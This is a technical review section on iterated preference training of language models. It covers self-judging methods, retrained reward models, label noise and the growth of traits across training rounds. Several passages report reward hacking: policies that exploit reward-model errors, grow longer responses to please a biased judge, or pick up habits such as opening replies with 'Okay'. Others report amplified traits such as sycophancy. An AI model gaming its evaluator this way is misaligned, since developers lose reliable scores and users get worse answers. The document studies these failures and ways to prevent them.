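*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* trains the judge directly. The model writes several judgments of the same response and then, acting as a meta-judge, picks the better judgment. DPO trains on these pairs of judgments as well as on pairs of responses. After four rounds, this raised the win rate to 39.44%, compared with 35.49% for the baseline. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the baseline fell from 28.2% to 27.3% in the last round, while the meta-judged model rose from 27.6% to 29.1%. Both changes are uncertain because the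 confidence intervals extend about two points on either side.

The judge itself drifted during training. After one round, the meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score in 98% of comparisons, up from 63%. When the scores were tied, it chose the judgment presented first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge's average score for responses from the starting model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds. That model had not changed, so the rise came from the judge. Scores close to the maximum also make it harder to separate good responses from better ones. The experiment used meta-judged data only in its first two rounds.

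### Using agreement as a sign of reliability

*CREAM* tries to detect unreliable labels by comparing successive versions of the judge. The current model and its predecessor each rank five responses to every prompt by implicit reward. The consistency rate C is the share of response pairs that both models rank in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then minimizes

$$C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

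where the second term swaps the winner and loser. The minimum lies where the fitted probability that y_w wins equals C, which gives the margin a finite target of β log(C/(1 − C)). At β = 10 and C = 0.92, the target is about 24, while a hard label would have none.

With this change, Llama-3's average reached 83.37% after two self-judged rounds and peaked at 83.65% after three. After five rounds it was still 82.73%, while the average with plain self-rewarding had fallen to 68.59%. Llama-2 ended its second round at 50.51%, compared with 40.08% without the change. A 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 finished at 57.46%, compared with 49.33% for plain self-rewarding.

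In the first round, however, the average consistency rate was only 0.39, so the loss put more weight on the reversed labels than on the original ones. One possible reason for the low rate is that *CREAM* has no earlier reference for the initial model and ranks responses by raw log-probability in that comparison, so the two rankings measure different things. Wang and colleagues consider the rate acceptable. Performance did improve in that round, but agreement between judges cannot explain the improvement.

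Later agreement was high, at 0.81 to 0.92, but the labels may still have been wrong. Wang and colleagues report that the judge's ranking accuracy was at most about 70%. If two judges are each right on 70% of pairs and agree on 92%, both are wrong on 26% of all pairs. Their mistakes are likely to overlap because one model trained on labels from the other. An outside reward model gave a better consistency signal for Llama-2, but not for Llama-3 on most benchmarks.

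Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), a method by Zhou and colleagues, compares two judges from the same model, the prompted judge and the implicit reward. It averages the prompted judge's verdict over two templates and both response orders. When either judge is more than 70% confident about a pair, an added loss pulls the other judge toward its prediction and makes that prediction more confident. DPO uses only the pairs on which both judges currently agree. SCIR recomputes the labels at every training step, so the judge changes within a round as well as between rounds.

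Three rounds of SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.81% to 24.92%. Plain self-rewarding left it at 10.74%, and training with an outside reward model raised it to 15.91%. Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.06% to 35.02%, with almost all of the gain in the first two rounds.

Agreement should help when the two judges make different mistakes. If one is right 70% of the time, the other 60%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. But SCIR also trains the judges to agree, which could make them share errors that the filter then misses. Zhou and colleagues did not find this problem on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where accuracy on agreed pairs from a standard reward-model benchmark rose over the rounds.

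They also removed the parts of SCIR one at a time in the third round on Mistral-7B. The win rate was 22.69% without the consistency loss and 22.43% without the step-by-step selection of agreed pairs. The model started that round at 18.49%, so most of the round's gain remained after either change. Both versions started from a model already trained with two rounds of full SCIR, so the test probably understates what the two parts contribute over a whole run.

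## Reward models retrained on the policy's outputs

Developers can also use separate networks to generate responses and to score them, and retrain both. In each round of iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers refit the reward model to new human comparisons of the latest policy's responses, then train the policy to score highly on it.

Developers repeat the process mainly to limit reward over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. As *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out, optimization can favor responses that the preference model overvalues, which amplifies its errors instead of averaging them out. If a reward model scores eight equally good responses with independent, normally distributed errors (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the top-scoring response is overrated by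 about 1.4 on average. New comparisons of the optimized policy's responses should reveal such errors, because these comparisons cover what the policy has learned to write.

### The reward model as the predictor

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) treats this loop as performative prediction, with the reward model in the role the policy has in iterated DPO. Developers deploy a reward model by optimizing a policy against it, then fit the next reward model on that policy's responses. Policy optimization is therefore part of the distribution map.

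The convergence theorem for repeated retraining requires the map to have bounded sensitivity. Wolf and colleagues argue that this condition generally fails here, because small changes in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) finds. Without bounded sensitivity, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence at a steady rate.

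The exact solution of the KL-penalized problem reweights the reference policy by exp(βr), where r is the reward model's score and β is the inverse of the penalty weight. A change in the scores therefore moves the policy by at most β/2 times as much. This bound is large in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, which uses a penalty weight of 0.0001, so β = 10,000. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, a score advantage of 0.0005 raises the first response's probability to 99.3%, and a disadvantage of the same size lowers it to 0.7%. PPO runs for a limited number of steps and may stop well short of the exact solution, so the trained policy may change less.

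Strong convexity can fail too. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, measured the curvature of a small reward network's loss at 81 points during training and found a direction of negative curvature at each one. Neither failure shows that the loop diverges, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

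Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, the policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold judge, labeled them in place of human raters. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters started from the same pretrained weights each round and learned from these labels. The policy then trained against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Most settings had eight random seeds, and one had four.

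Over-optimization became less severe over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero after the KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200. By the fourth, policies that had restarted from the supervised model still scored above zero at high divergences. The gap between the gold judge's and the reward model's scores also narrowed. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained in every setting.

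Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling from all rounds while keeping the total number of comparisons constant was less effective, and training only on the newest comparisons was slightly worse still. Much of the benefit of pooling may therefore come from the amount of data, since the pooled set was four times as large as the others by the fourth round.

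Combining successive reward models was a weaker substitute for pooling. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or weights did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the average or lowest score had nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was the most robust choice. When the policy instead kept its weights between rounds and the reward model was trained on a constant-sized sample of data from all rounds, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from weights between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had over-optimized most did not recover.

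Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two judges' scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergences. But even identical distributions would not prove agreement, because the judges could give the same set of scores to different responses.

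### What ordinary training leaves out

Gauthier and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by writing responses, and the reward model follows by fitting the data they produce. Let θ be the policy's weights, φ*(θ) the weights of the reward model fitted to its responses, and J the average reward minus the KL penalty. Changing θ affects J in two ways:

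$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the parameter-steering term, measures how the policy's responses change the next reward model and how that change affects the policy's reward. PPO and similar methods leave out the second term.

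Following the full gradient is equivalent to ordinary training with an adjusted reward:

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)-\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\,\ell(y)$$

Here ℓ(y) is the reward model's loss on response y, H is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss, and ḡ is the average gradient of the reward over the policy's responses. The adjustment estimates how much the policy's average reward would change if the reward model trained on slightly more copies of y. If the reward model overrates y, training on y usually lowers the scores of y and similar responses, so the adjustment is negative.

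The full gradient can lead to better responses because a retrained reward model may be accurate on average for the current policy. Suppose the reward model is trained on numerical ratings by minimizing squared error and includes a freely trainable constant. At the minimum, its errors on the policy's responses average to zero, so the policy's average reward equals its average true quality. Maximizing the reward after retraining then means maximizing true quality minus the KL penalty. This argument does not apply to pairwise comparisons, which leave the constant undetermined. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the steering term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model toward overestimating them, so accounting for retraining does not by itself prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

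A one-dimensional version of their linear example shows how ordinary retraining can go wrong. A response is a number y with true quality U(y) = 10·exp(−0.3(y − 3)²), which peaks at y = 3. The reward model can only score it as wy. The policy maximizes wy − y²/(2β) with β = 5, so it chooses y = 5w.

If y starts near zero and the reward model takes small steps toward the true quality of each new response, y passes 3 and settles at about 4.67, where the true quality is only 4.35. The reward model scores this response correctly, so new labels don't change it. But it scores the best response 2.8 instead of 10, and its scores rise with y where the true quality falls steeply. Following the full gradient would instead lead to y ≈ 2.90, with a quality of 9.97.

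Wolf and colleagues suggest that a performatively stable reward model would not be over-optimized. The reward model in this example is stable, yet the policy has still gone past the best response. Refitting the reward model completely in every round would not help, because each refit would multiply a small deviation from y = 4.67 by about −5.7, and the loop would overshoot by more each time.

### Correcting the gradient

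Gauthier and colleagues call their correction foresighted policy optimization (FPO). Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network, so they replace it with the identity matrix and consider only how training on a response changes that response's own score. With squared error, the correction added to the reward is proportional to

$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2$$

This relaxed version penalizes overrated responses and favors underrated ones. It also puts the true quality U into the policy's objective, although the reward model's only purpose is to estimate U.

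A second version, called lookahead, doesn't need U when choosing responses. In its simplest form, it adds to the reward the change in a response's score between two successive reward models, r_t(y) − r_(t−1)(y), because a score that has just fallen was probably too high. Optimistic methods apply the same kind of extrapolation to win rates. This change is zero once the reward model stops changing, so lookahead can alter the path of training but cannot remove a bad stable point, such as y = 4.67 in the example.

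In the first toy test, a response was a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affected its quality. With ordinary retraining and a linear reward model, the policy increasingly used the other 47 to raise its score, and true quality fell. In the second test, a response was a list of ten numbers, and the reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units that kept only the last 50 labeled responses. Over 4,000 rounds of ordinary retraining, the policy approached the best response and then drifted away. With the relaxed correction, the policy came close to the best response in both tests. Because this correction uses the true quality, the tests don't separate the benefit of foresight from that of better information.

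The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. A frozen copy of the same model judged responses by the probability it assigned them. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short responses to one prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest reward, with or without a correction. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

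| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version had an advantage because it used the judge to evaluate all eight candidates, while ordinary training used the judge only to label the chosen response. The relaxed version also declined to answer some simple questions, such as what share of the brain people use, and a judge focused on truthfulness may rate a refusal above a wrong answer.

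Lookahead provides a fairer test, and its estimates had the correct sign for 93% of candidates, but its gain was small. The one-sided p-value was 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided), and each method had only one training run. The test also did not include the untrained model, so it does not show that ordinary training made the model worse.

### Why retraining helped in one study and failed in the other

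The two studies measure success differently. Wolf and colleagues compare later rounds with the first, while Gauthier and colleagues compare ordinary retraining with a corrected version and, in the toy tests, with the best possible response. Retraining could therefore improve on a single round and still fall well short of the optimum. Gauthier and colleagues did not test a frozen reward model, so their results do not show that retraining is worse than not retraining.

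The training setups also differ in ways that affect how quickly errors can build up.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, toy network | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for each reward-model update | All rounds, in the best setting | Last 50 labeled responses | Four newest comparisons |
| Reward model's starting weights | Same pretrained model every round | Previous reward model | Previous reward model |
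| What the reward model can adjust | Network of 70 or 160 million parameters | Two layers of 32 units | Final layer only |
| Policy's starting weights | Supervised model, in the best setting | Previous policy | Previous policy |
| Length of the loop | 4 rounds | 4,000 rounds | 500 steps |

The results mostly agree where both studies varied the same choice. Keeping the full history of labeled responses let the toy policy approach the best response even with ordinary retraining. Keeping the last 500 responses instead of only the last one did not consistently prevent the failure. A small reward model can fit the newest responses by becoming less accurate on older ones, and keeping the older ones in the training data penalizes that loss of accuracy. Pooling old and new data also slows the loop, because the newest batch is only a quarter of the data by the fourth round.

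Reward-model capacity mattered in both studies. Widening the toy network from 32 to 256 units per layer largely eliminated the failure, and the larger reward models did better in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. More capacity lets a reward model fit new responses without losing accuracy elsewhere. Pooling alone would not be enough in the one-number example, because no straight line through the origin can represent a peak at y = 3.

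The policy's starting weights may also explain part of the difference. Restarting from the supervised model removes the bad behavior the policy learned from the last reward model, while a policy that keeps its weights must unlearn that behavior, often from less varied responses. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the policy that kept its weights failed even though its reward models trained on data from every round. Gauthier and colleagues did not test restarting, so its effect in their setting is unknown.

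Targeted retraining can also fail at a larger scale. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a clinical counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then, about 60% of the replies to test prompts began with "Okay", up from almost none.

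Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 pairs targeting such habits to the reward model's original 30,000 examples and trained a new policy. MindEval scores again rose and then fell, and most of the habits the policy exploited were new. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, 78.5% and 78.6%. This fits the account by Gauthier and colleagues, in which the policy has moved on to new errors by the time the reward model corrects the old ones. However, Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, and an automatic judge and the old reward model selected the new pairs. New comparisons by psychologists might have corrected more errors.

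Their own method changes the reward during training instead. Every five updates, another language model checks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly and can add a penalty for one of them. With these penalties, the counselor's MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The method can only penalize habits that have already appeared in several responses.

### When the raters change

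Wolf et al. and Gauthier et al. both used a frozen model as the judge. Human raters, however, may change their judgments as they get used to a model, so the model would influence how it is judged even if developers collected new labels in every round.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured how users' ratings of a model changed over a month of use. They altered Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example through humor and simulated emotion. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference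 was 4 points, because participants had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the others more. Helpfulness ratings did not clearly differ between the two groups of versions, and this did not change significantly over the month.

A reward model trained on first impressions would therefore rate the engagingness advantage of relationship-seeking behavior almost three times as high as experienced users did. Retraining on ratings from experienced users could reduce this error, but the labels would then depend on which models the raters had used before. Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on the changed ratings, so it is unknown how much those ratings would change the policy.

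Other preferences may shift toward AI as people use it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may not last. A change in whom people want to talk to also need not change how they would rank two responses.

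People's general views about how AI should behave seem more stable. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described their preferences in November 2023. Although 76% now used language models more often, 92% agreed that their original description still applied. Seeing their earlier words may have encouraged them to agree, and 47% edited the description when given the chance, though usually slightly. These results are compatible with the changes that Kirk and colleagues found, because someone can keep the same general preferences while growing tired of a particular style.

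## Errors and traits carried from one round to the next

The exact solutions leave out labeling noise and the weights a model carries over from the previous round. In practice, a mistake in one batch can affect every later model, even when the judge is a separate model or a fixed rule.

### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose a judge usually prefers response A to response B, but the only label for the pair marks B as the winner. The model starts with a 50% probability on each response and is trained using IPO with β = 10. The loss is smallest at a margin of 5, so a round that minimizes it exactly raises B's probability to 99.3%.

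Two samples from the new policy differ only 1.3% of the time, so the judge can seldom correct the error. If the latest model also becomes the reference, a correct label moves the log-odds by 5 in A's favor, which only brings the two responses back to 50% each. With the original reference, the same label would raise A's probability to 99.3%.

Random mistakes would largely cancel if the judge kept comparing the same responses. If each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the effective probability that response i beats response j is

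$$\tfrac12+(1-2p)\left(P_{ij}-\tfrac12\right)$$

For IPO, randomly flipping a fraction p of the labels is the same as multiplying β by 1 − 2p. Flipping 10% of the labels has the effect of lowering β by 20%, and flipping half removes the signal. With plentiful labels, random errors therefore weaken each round's update but reverse its direction only if more than half the labels are wrong.

Flipped labels also affect DPO because they generally break an exact Bradley-Terry fit. In the earlier example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 94% of the time. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers these rates to 74%, 74% and 85%, but a Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two would give 89% for the third. The DPO result can then depend on which responses the language model samples.

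A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a wrong label on one prompt can change its responses to others. Random errors push the weights in many directions and partly cancel. Errors that favor the same feature, such as response length, add up across the batch. If the next round starts from the resulting weights and its labels have the same bias, the errors add up across rounds too.

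Training can favor responses that appear in neither half of a preference pair. DPO and IPO constrain only the margin between the winner and the loser, so both responses can become less probable. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that during a single round of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the winners' log-probability fell while the model got better at separating winners from losers. A small fall accompanied better win rates, but with further training the model overfitted the pairs and its win rate dropped. In an iterated run, the lost probability goes to text that the judge has not compared, and the next batch contains more of it.

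### Random flips and merged references

To test whether a reference that follows the model accumulates errors, Fu and Xue flipped labels at random in the three-round Llama experiment described earlier. Each round was one pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The first round used 12,000 human-labeled pairs. In later rounds, UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, scored the policy's own responses to form new pairs.

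TPMM-DPO replaces the reference model with a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. It keeps those policies frozen and learns only how much each one contributes. The goal is for the merged model to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. A bonus for spreading the contributions keeps the average from collapsing onto one policy.

The table gives win rates against the supervised starting model after rounds 1, 2 and 3, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The first round is the same for both methods because there are no earlier policies to merge.

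| Labels flipped | Plain iterated DPO | Merged reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

Without flips, plain iterated DPO improved in every round. With 10% of the labels flipped, it lost 1.8 points in the third round. Chance could produce a drop of that size on 1,000 test prompts, but other measures fell as well. The win rate on prompts from a different dataset dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%, and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's responses dropped from 28.7% to 23.4%. UltraRM's average score also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589. Since the labels came from UltraRM before the flips, a mismatch between the training judge and the test judge cannot explain the decline. The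 exact theory cannot explain it either, because in that theory 10% noise would only have slowed the improvement.

The last row can be explained without errors accumulating across rounds. When 70% of the labels are wrong, training on them makes the model prefer worse responses, and each round trains it in the same direction.

Merging helped most at low noise levels. In the third round, it added 6.9 points with no flipped labels, 8.7 with 10% flipped and 5.7 with 30% flipped. Since it helped even without added noise, filtering out wrong labels cannot be its only benefit. At 50% and 70%, the merged runs also declined in the third round, because averaging past policies cannot recover information missing from the labels.

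Learning how much each past policy contributes also mattered. At 10% noise, a merged reference that weighted all past policies equally avoided the third-round decline but reached only 63.7%. A version of DPO that corrects its loss for the rate of flipped labels reached 65.9% without merging. The 68.4% for learned merging is probably somewhat too high, because Fu and Xue chose the size of the spreading bonus using the same win rates they report.

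### When an answer checker is wrong

In mathematics, developers can replace the judge with a rule that a response wins if its final answer is correct. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) labels pairs this way and adds a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the winner's probability. It reports large gains on GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

Adding the extra term made results worse in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), which ran three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. According to the study, the term helps when the supervised starting model is substantially undertrained. The study's default setting used responses from a mix of sources, not just the current policy, and scored 51.2% on MATH, compared with 49.5% for purely on-policy sampling.

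A fixed checker still accepts some faulty solutions, because faulty reasoning can reach the correct answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this problem gets worse on hard questions. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of faulty solutions. If the model solves a question properly half the time, about 5% of the accepted solutions are faulty. If it solves the question properly only 5% of the time, about 49% of them are.

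Three mathematicians tested this prediction on accepted responses from Qwen3-8B. They judged 28% of the accepted responses faulty on questions where the first two attempts included one accepted and one rejected response. The share was 35% on questions that needed three or four attempts to produce both, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Drawing more responses per question therefore produces more training pairs, but a higher proportion of them have a faulty response marked as preferred.

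Rao and colleagues then ran four rounds of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 40,000 questions per round, β = 10 and the latest model as the reference. They also tested an alternative, PACE, which draws only two responses per question. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one failed attempt and the correct answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. PACE keeps the correction only if its reasoning still leads to the correct answer when the stated answer is removed.

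The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, which was 17.9% before training. In the runs with false answers, the researchers replaced 20% of the answer key with "0".

| Method | Answer key | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 16 responses per question | Original | 21.5 | – | – | 20.7 |
| PACE | Original | 19.8 | – | – | 22.2 |
| DPO, 2 responses per question | 20% false | 20.0 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 |
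| DPO, 16 responses per question | 20% false | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| PACE | 20% false | 18.3 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.4 |

With the original answers, the decline for 16 responses was less than a point. Rao and colleagues attribute this decline to a growing number of faulty winners. Qwen3-4B rose from 55.2% before training to 57.8% with the same setting, slightly ahead of PACE, so sampling many responses does not always hurt the final model.

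The results with false answers are harder to explain. Sampling 16 responses produced one that matched a false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for two responses, yet the two-response run lost far more accuracy. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of useful pairs, but the false answers reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, from 4,221 to 3,722. With the original answers, two responses per question produced a final accuracy of 21.7% from about 5,200 pairs. A shortage of that size seems unlikely to lower accuracy by 9 points, so something else probably contributed.

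### Longer responses under a fixed judge

Errors that favor length are easy to see because length is easy to measure. The next table follows Mistral-7B-Instruct through three rounds of training with each of three losses. In each round, the model wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 new prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, scored the responses, and training used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Win rates are length-controlled and measured against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, and lengths are in characters.

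| Loss | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Win rate | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| | Length | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| IPO | Win rate | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| | Length | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
| Self-play | Win rate | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| | Length | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |

The self-play loss (with β = 1,000) sets a separate target for each response. A response that wins more than half the time against the current policy should become more probable, and one that wins less than half should become less probable. DPO and IPO set a target only for the difference between the two responses.

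PairRM ranked every new model above its predecessor under all three losses, even though the DPO and IPO models were getting worse by another measure. Part of the reason may be PairRM's bias toward long responses, especially for IPO, where length grew by 57% in the second round. But length cannot explain everything, because the DPO and self-play models finished 6 points apart with responses of almost the same length. The DPO and IPO models also got worse at skills that PairRM did not test. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.9% before training to 32.3% after three rounds of DPO and 37.5% after three rounds of IPO, while the self-play model scored 42.7%.

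Iterated DPO has done better in other runs. The AI company Snorkel ran three rounds from the same starting model with the same judge and reached a win rate of 26.4%, although the average response grew to 2,736 characters. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the self-play loss raised the win rate from 22.9% to 31.7%, 35.2% and 38.8% over three rounds, while the average response length increased by only 9%.

### Traits that grow from one model to the next

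A trait in the initial model could also push every round in the same direction, as a judge's bias can. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when models train on their predecessors' outputs. They seeded an initial model with one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, emotional tone ("bliss"). GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100 in responses to 12 prompts. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's in the fourth cycle or later.

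In the supervised version, each cycle restarted from the initial model and trained it to imitate the previous model's responses. Traits mostly faded or stayed the same. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the lucky trait grew in some runs that started from 24 seed examples but faded almost completely with 26. When the researchers repeated the rare runs that amplified a trait, using new random seeds, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs that reused the seeded model and in 1 of 170 that retrained it. Training on free-form documents instead of chat responses produced amplification in 12 of 270 runs.

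The DPO version began by teaching Qwen3-4B-Instruct the trait with 100 preference pairs. In each later cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. This fixed rule, which involved no judge, simulates users who always prefer the newest model. Each cycle trained the latest model on 40 to 160 pairs, with that same model as the reference and β between 2.5 and 40.

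Under these conditions, the lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. When each cycle restarted from the initial model instead, the traits generally did not grow. The one exception used a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle, but the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

### Why DPO amplified the traits

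The choice of winners and losers explains much of the difference. Define u_t as the log ratio of a response's probability under model t to its probability under the initial model, which is positive for responses that the trait has made more likely. Because the winners come from model t and the losers from the initial model, the result by Pukdee and colleagues described earlier implies that u_t is also the response's Bradley-Terry score. DPO therefore rewards each response according to how much its probability has already risen.

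A round that reaches the exact solution adds βu_t to the reference's log-probabilities, up to a constant. Suppose again that a real round moves the model only a fraction η of the way from its starting weights to that solution. Each round then multiplies u by a factor that depends on the starting weights and the reference.

| Starting weights | Reference | Factor per cycle | Factor for β = 10, η = 0.05 |
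|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | Latest model | 1 + ηβ | 1.50 |
| Latest model | Initial model | 1 + η(β − 1) | 1.45 |
| Initial model | Latest model | η(1 + β) | 0.55 |
| Initial model | Initial model | ηβ | 0.50 |

Roe and colleagues tested the first and last rows, so their experiment changed the starting weights and the reference together. In this simplified model, the starting weights account for nearly all of the difference in the result. Over four cycles, continuing from the latest weights multiplies the original shift by 4.4 with a fixed reference and by 5.1 with a moving one. Restarting shrinks the shift to less than a tenth of its original size with either reference. In the exact theory, however, the starting weights would be irrelevant and the trait would grow in all four rows.

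Imitation has no such multiplier, so a model trained to copy its predecessor can at best reproduce u_t, whichever weights it starts from. Two further tests by Roe and colleagues fit this. When they trained on documents, continuing from the latest weights did not amplify traits. In supervised training on hopelessness, it did not change the overall pattern. Small samples can still push a trait up by chance, which may be why amplification appeared with 30 or 40 examples per cycle but not with 250 or more.

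The rejected responses also do not have to come from the initial model. The lucky trait still grew reliably when Roe and colleagues took them from the model two cycles back. In that case, the score reflects only the latest change in the policy, so training extends whatever change the previous cycle made.

### Coherence and variety

In the supervised and document experiments, amplified models usually became less coherent, and one lucky model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. With continued DPO, coherence scores generally stayed high and dropped sharply in only three of the lucky runs. Those runs combined large amounts of data (120 or 160 pairs per cycle) with weak penalties for moving away from the reference (β = 20 or 40).

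Responses could score high on coherence even after their style had changed. In a bliss run, the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth cycle, and the responses turned into strings of brief, repetitive reassurances. The responses were typically long, so measuring their total length would not have revealed the problem.

Amplification also differed from concentration on a single response. Roe and colleagues estimated the number of plausible next tokens at each step. This number rose at first as the lucky trait grew, then fell in the three runs that lost coherence. A trait can therefore spread while the policy's responses become more varied, and a check for falling entropy would miss it.

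## Comparing the stability conditions with the reported declines

The convergence conditions depend on the reference-refresh weight α, the on-policy share λ and the inverse temperature β. Most studies of iterated DPO report enough detail to work out all three values. The table's theory column lists the predicted behavior of exact rounds at each run's settings.

| Run | α | λ | Nominal β | Judge | Rounds | Exact theory | Observed |
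|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Xue, clean labels | 1 | 0 in round 1, then 1 | 10 | Humans in round 1, then a fixed reward model | 3 | Concentrates on the judge's favorite | Rises every round |
| Fu and Xue, 10% of labels flipped | 1 | 0 in round 1, then 1 | 10 | Same, with flips | 3 | Concentrates more slowly | Rises, then falls in round 3 |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, Zephyr on fixed pairs | 0 | 0 | 10 or 100 | Fixed labels | 2 | No change after round 1 | Rises slightly, then falls sharply |
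| Chen, Liu and colleagues, DICE on Llama-3 | 1 | About 0.9 | 10 or 100 | The model's implicit reward | 3 | Keeps moving in the same direction | Rises twice, then falls |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, DICE on Zephyr | 1 | About 0.5 | 10 or 100 | The model's implicit reward | 3 | Keeps moving in the same direction | Rises twice, then falls |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3 judging itself | Unclear | 1 | 10 | The model's implicit reward | 5 | Stays put if α = 0, keeps moving if α = 1 | Rises once, then falls four times |
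| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3 with outside judge | Unclear | 1 | 10 | Fixed reward model plus answer labels | 2 | Settles if α = 0, concentrates if α = 1 | Rises, then falls |
| Rao and colleagues, 16 responses per question | 1 | 1 | 10 | Answer checker | 4 | Concentrates on accepted answers | Round 4 slightly below round 1 |
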